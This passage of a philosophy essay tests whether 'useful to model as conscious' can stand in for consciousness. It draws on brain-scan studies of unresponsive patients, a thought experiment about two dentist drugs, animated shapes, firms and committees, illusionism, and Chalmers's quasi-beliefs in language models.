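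Prediction is also probably not why we attribute experience to one another. A father may predict his newborn daughter's crying better from the clock than from what he imagines she feels, but he doesn't conclude that she feels nothing. The work on the phenomenal stance suggests that he attributes feelings to her largely because he cares what happens to her.

Even where talk about feelings helps us predict what a system will do, something other than feelings may explain why. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that developers train language models to reproduce the patterns of human conversation. A model may therefore describe a feeling because people do, whether or not it has that feeling. According to *The Language Trap*, a 2024 study by Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming found that two thirds of the American adults surveyed attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT. This finding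 shows how people respond to a system that talks as they do, but it doesn't establish whether they are right.

After an accident, a press officer may write that the company is devastated, because the public expects such a statement. We can predict the statement quite reliably, and even that the company will cancel its summer party. But we can't infer from either prediction whether the company feels devastated, because a company that wanted only to protect its reputation would do the same.

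### Patients who answer only in a scanner

We can examine people's brains as well as their behaviour for evidence of consciousness, so the premise that behaviour is our only evidence is false for people. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a serious injury. In 2006, Adrian Owen and his colleagues scanned her brain while asking her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Each request produced a pattern of brain activity similar to that of healthy volunteers.

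Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, looked for such responses in 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres. They gave instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" and recorded brain activity with a scanner, scalp electrodes, or both. Examiners who didn't know the results tested at the bedside whether the patients could follow commands.

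| Patients | Number tested | Responded on a brain test |
|---|---|---|
| No visible response to commands | 241 | 60 (25%) |
| Visible response to commands | 112 | 43 (38%) |

Some of the 241 patients in the first row had shown signs of awareness at the bedside, such as following an object with their eyes. These included slightly more than half of the 60 who responded on a brain test. The rest of the 60 had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state, so doctors would have considered them unconscious based on their behaviour.

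The second row shows that the brain tests found no response in over 60 percent of the patients who could visibly follow commands. The tasks required patients to concentrate for minutes, and the researchers had set strict standards to avoid false alarms. If the tests also detect only 38 percent of the patients who can follow commands but can't show it, then about 156 of the 241 could follow commands, not 60. This is only a rough illustration, because the detection rate may differ between the two groups. The share of patients with hidden responses also varied from 2 to 45 percent between centres, and the scanner and the electrodes agreed only slightly more often than chance.

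A defender of the criterion can accept all this. If a patient's brain shows the expected pattern every time a doctor mentions tennis, the best model of the patient is probably one in which she hears, understands and tries. So the study shows that the criterion should count brain activity as well as outward behaviour. But it also shows that a person can be aware when nobody at the bedside finds it useful to model her as aware, since we would say that the scanner revealed awareness she already had.

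Inferring "she has experiences" from "she follows commands" also takes a further step, which we take confidently because her brain is like ours and we know from our own case that following such instructions involves experience. You don't learn that you have a headache by noticing that "I have a headache" predicts your behaviour well. In *Heterophenomenology versus critical phenomenology*, Velmans argues that even an experimenter's reports about other people rest first on the experimenter's own experience.

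The second premise is false of how we know about one another's minds, which is where the argument began. Your own case alone would be weak support for a general rule, but other people have brains, ancestors and injuries similar to yours, and they describe similar pains. The premise is closer to the truth for committees. A committee has no brain of its own to compare with ours, so we could judge whether it is conscious from little besides its behaviour and organisation.

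### Differences nobody can detect

The third premise assumes that we can ignore whatever we can't check. In its strongest form, this means that a claim no evidence could support is meaningless, which seems too strong. The number of ants that left a particular nest on a particular day in 1850 was either odd or even, though nobody will ever know which.

A milder form of this view is that such differences make no practical difference. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) adopt the pragmatist rule of asking whether a distinction matters in practice. For example, your experience of red might not be like mine. We would still both stop at red lights and call the same things red, so they think a pragmatist may ignore the possibility.

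This is fairly persuasive for colours, but not for pain. Suppose a dentist offers you two drugs, and either one will keep you still during the operation and leave you with no memory of it. One drug prevents the pain, while the other lets you feel it and then erases the memory. Most of us would pay a lot for the first drug, even though an observer would see the same thing either way.

Dennett discusses a harmless version of this problem. Experimenters flash a word such as "scared" on a screen and immediately cover it with a pattern. People say they saw no word, but when asked to complete a word beginning with "fri", they are more likely to choose "fright". Either they saw the word and forgot it at once, or they took in the information without being conscious of it. They can't tell which happened. Dennett thinks a theory well supported by other experiments could give us a reason to prefer one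 explanation.

He may be right, and a similar theory might tell us which of the dentist's drugs works by preventing pain. But then the difference would be detectable, and the third premise wouldn't apply to it. If no theory could ever tell us, we would still want the drug that prevents pain, so the difference would still matter. Either way, we can't ignore the difference. A pragmatist might answer that our preference makes no sense if nothing could ever show which drug we had received, but few patients would stop caring which one they got.

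### Lightning, triangles and changing observers

A person who knows little physics may find it useful to think of lightning as wanting the easiest way to the ground. She can then predict that a metal rod on the roof will protect the chimney. If her only alternative is to guess, lightning has a goal according to the usefulness criterion. We can remove this false positive by comparing her model with one based on electrical resistance, which predicts more. Calling the storm angry as well would not improve even her own predictions.

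Moving shapes are a harder case. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short film in which two triangles and a circle moved around a box with an opening. Viewers described a bully, a fight and an escape. Leibo and his colleagues mention the study as an example of treating things as persons by accident. A viewer who assumes that the circle is frightened of the big triangle may well predict the next few seconds better than she would with any geometrical rule she could think of. The film-makers planned the movements to look that way, but she can make the prediction without knowing that.

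We could settle the matter for the film with an intervention, such as drawing a wall across the circle's path. The circle would pass straight through, because the film can't respond to anything. Suppose a programmer now turns the circle into a character in a game, where it goes round walls, hides longer after a narrow escape and avoids the corner where the triangle last caught it. Calling the circle "frightened" predicts all this in new situations too, so the game passes the test that the film failed, but hardly anyone would think that the circle feels fear.

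Whether it is useful to model something as conscious also depends on who is observing it. Suppose a woman in a hospital can follow commands mentally but can't move. Modelling her as conscious doesn't help her nurse predict her behaviour, but it helps a researcher with a scanner predict her brain activity. If usefulness to the available observers determined whether she was conscious, she would become conscious when the hospital got a scanner, even though she hadn't changed.

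Asking what would be useful to an observer who had all the evidence doesn't solve this problem, because Nozick's Martians, who know everything physical about us, would have no use for modelling any of us as conscious. To get sensible verdicts, a defender has to choose an observer who knows more than the nurse and less than the Martians, and the criterion doesn't determine how much more or less. For agency, a defender could answer the same difficulty by saying that the agent model only had to capture a real pattern in behaviour. That answer doesn't help with experience, because the circle in the game also has a real pattern of fearful behaviour.

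### Counting a firm and its workers

We also use the word "conscious" to decide whose suffering counts. Suppose a government can rescue either a firm with 100 workers or 120 self-employed people, but not both, and each person who isn't rescued would suffer a loss that we score as 5 units. The workers' losses would total 500 units and those of the self-employed 600, so if nothing else matters, the government should help the self-employed.

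Now suppose that economists find it useful to model the failing firm as suffering, and we add 200 units for the firm. The total for the firm and its workers rises to 700, so the government should rescue the firm instead. But if the model is useful only because the workers' distress affects what the firm does, we have counted that distress twice. The owners could also increase the total by splitting the firm into ten companies, if someone found it useful to model each one as suffering.

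But if the firm has an experience of its own as well as those of its workers, which is how Schwitzgebel thinks of the United States, adding something for it isn't double counting. To know which total is right, we have to know whether the firm itself feels anything, which is the question we were supposed to avoid by using the criterion.

### If experience is an illusion

The best reply to most of these objections is illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, although it seems to us that it does. Dennett says that on his theory consciousness is "more like stage magic than black magic". On this view, you know from your own case only that you believe you have experiences of a special kind. That belief is real and needs explaining, but experiences of that kind don't exist, so the usefulness criterion can't leave them out.

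Many people find this impossible to accept. A stage magician can seem to saw a woman in half without doing so, but it is hard to see how you could seem to be in agony without something being badly wrong. Illusionists can agree that something is badly wrong, and say that it consists of the state's effects on you, such as holding your attention and making you desperate for it to stop.

Even if illusionists are right, the usefulness criterion doesn't follow, because whether a system has the illusion of experience depends on how the system works. If Graziano's theory is correct, for instance, people think they have experiences because their brains contain a simplified model of their own attention. We could look for such a model in a committee, and its agenda might be a crude one. But whether the committee has such a model doesn't depend on how useful people find it to call the committee worried.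 Illusionism would give us a reason to replace questions about experience with questions about internal organisation, which observers can still answer incorrectly.

### Replacing the word one purpose at a time

Another reply is that "conscious" is a vague word with several uses, and that we should find a better tool for each. Leibo and colleagues do this for "person". They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate, much as a law may allow someone to use land but not sell it. A society can assign some of these without anyone showing that the recipient is conscious. For example, a court can arrest a ship that has caused damage and sell it to pay the victims if the owners don't appear. In 2017, New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, partly because the local Māori regard it as an ancestor.

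They reason similarly about an AI that someone has appointed to carry out his will. It needs to be competent, consistent and faithful to his wishes, but it doesn't need to consciously intend anything. The same is true of firms. A bank that lends to a building company needs to know whether the company can keep its promises and whether a court can make it pay, but gains nothing by asking whether the company is conscious.

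Protection from suffering doesn't fit this approach as well. Leibo and colleagues grant that the question "does it suffer?" helped reformers argue against industrial farming, which their own societies practiced. If a pig's claim to protection comes from a status the community confers, it is hard to say what the community was getting wrong before it conferred that status. Leibo and colleagues answer that critics can still point to a norm's harmful effects. But the main harm to pigs is their suffering, so the critics would be relying on consciousness again.

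Leibo and colleagues also complain of a double standard. When people argue for an entity's rights, the possibility that it is conscious is enough to start a debate, but when they argue that it can't be responsible, they demand impossible proof of its inner states. Leibo and colleagues conclude that people mostly use consciousness as a rhetorical tool. But it may be reasonable to require less evidence to protect something that might suffer than to blame it, because mistakes about protection and mistakes about blame have different consequences.

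In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers suggests a way to keep what is useful about the criterion without redefining anything. He describes the language models we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as expressing that belief. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, and he doesn't say whether a quasi-belief is also a real belief. His definition therefore avoids DeVita's objection, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, that interpretationism attributes too many mental states to AI.

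The new term would be just as convenient for collectives. Tollefsen and Moen could agree that a central bank quasi-believes inflation will fall, and forecast its next decision, while still disagreeing about whether it believes anything. *From cacophony to hierarchy* extends the idea to experience and uses the term "quasi-experiences". "Usefully modelled as conscious" then means "having quasi-experiences", which leaves open whether these are genuine experiences.

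Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, argues that this tells us too little. Chalmers himself accepts that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has them. Congdon thinks we eventually need to know whether a language model has real beliefs. That is fair, and it is a reason to keep investigating rather than let quasi-belief replace belief. Congdon adds that a quasi-belief isn't much use if one instruction can reverse it. This seems overstated, since investors would want to know a central bank's current goals even if a new law could reverse them overnight.

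If we go through what people use the word "conscious" for, the criterion can do some of the work.

| Job | Can usefulness take it over? |
|---|---|
| Predicting what a collective will do | Yes, though attributing beliefs, goals and attention is usually enough |
| Deciding who can make a contract or owe damages | Yes, because the law can assign these roles without asking about experience |
| Listing what a science of consciousness must explain | Partly, since researchers can record reports without deciding whether they are true |
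| Finding out whether a patient is aware | As evidence, but a patient for whom the model predicts nothing may still be aware |
| Deciding whose suffering counts | No, because the firm and the circle in the game could qualify without feeling anything |
| Asking whether there is anything it is like to be a group | No, because this is the question the criterion leaves out |

Economists, diplomats and courts mostly need the first two jobs done when they deal with collectives, so they could drop the word "conscious" and lose very little. Someone who wants to know whether closing a firm would harm anyone besides its workers, owners and customers still needs the word, and she can't find out by forecasting the firm's behavior more accurately.
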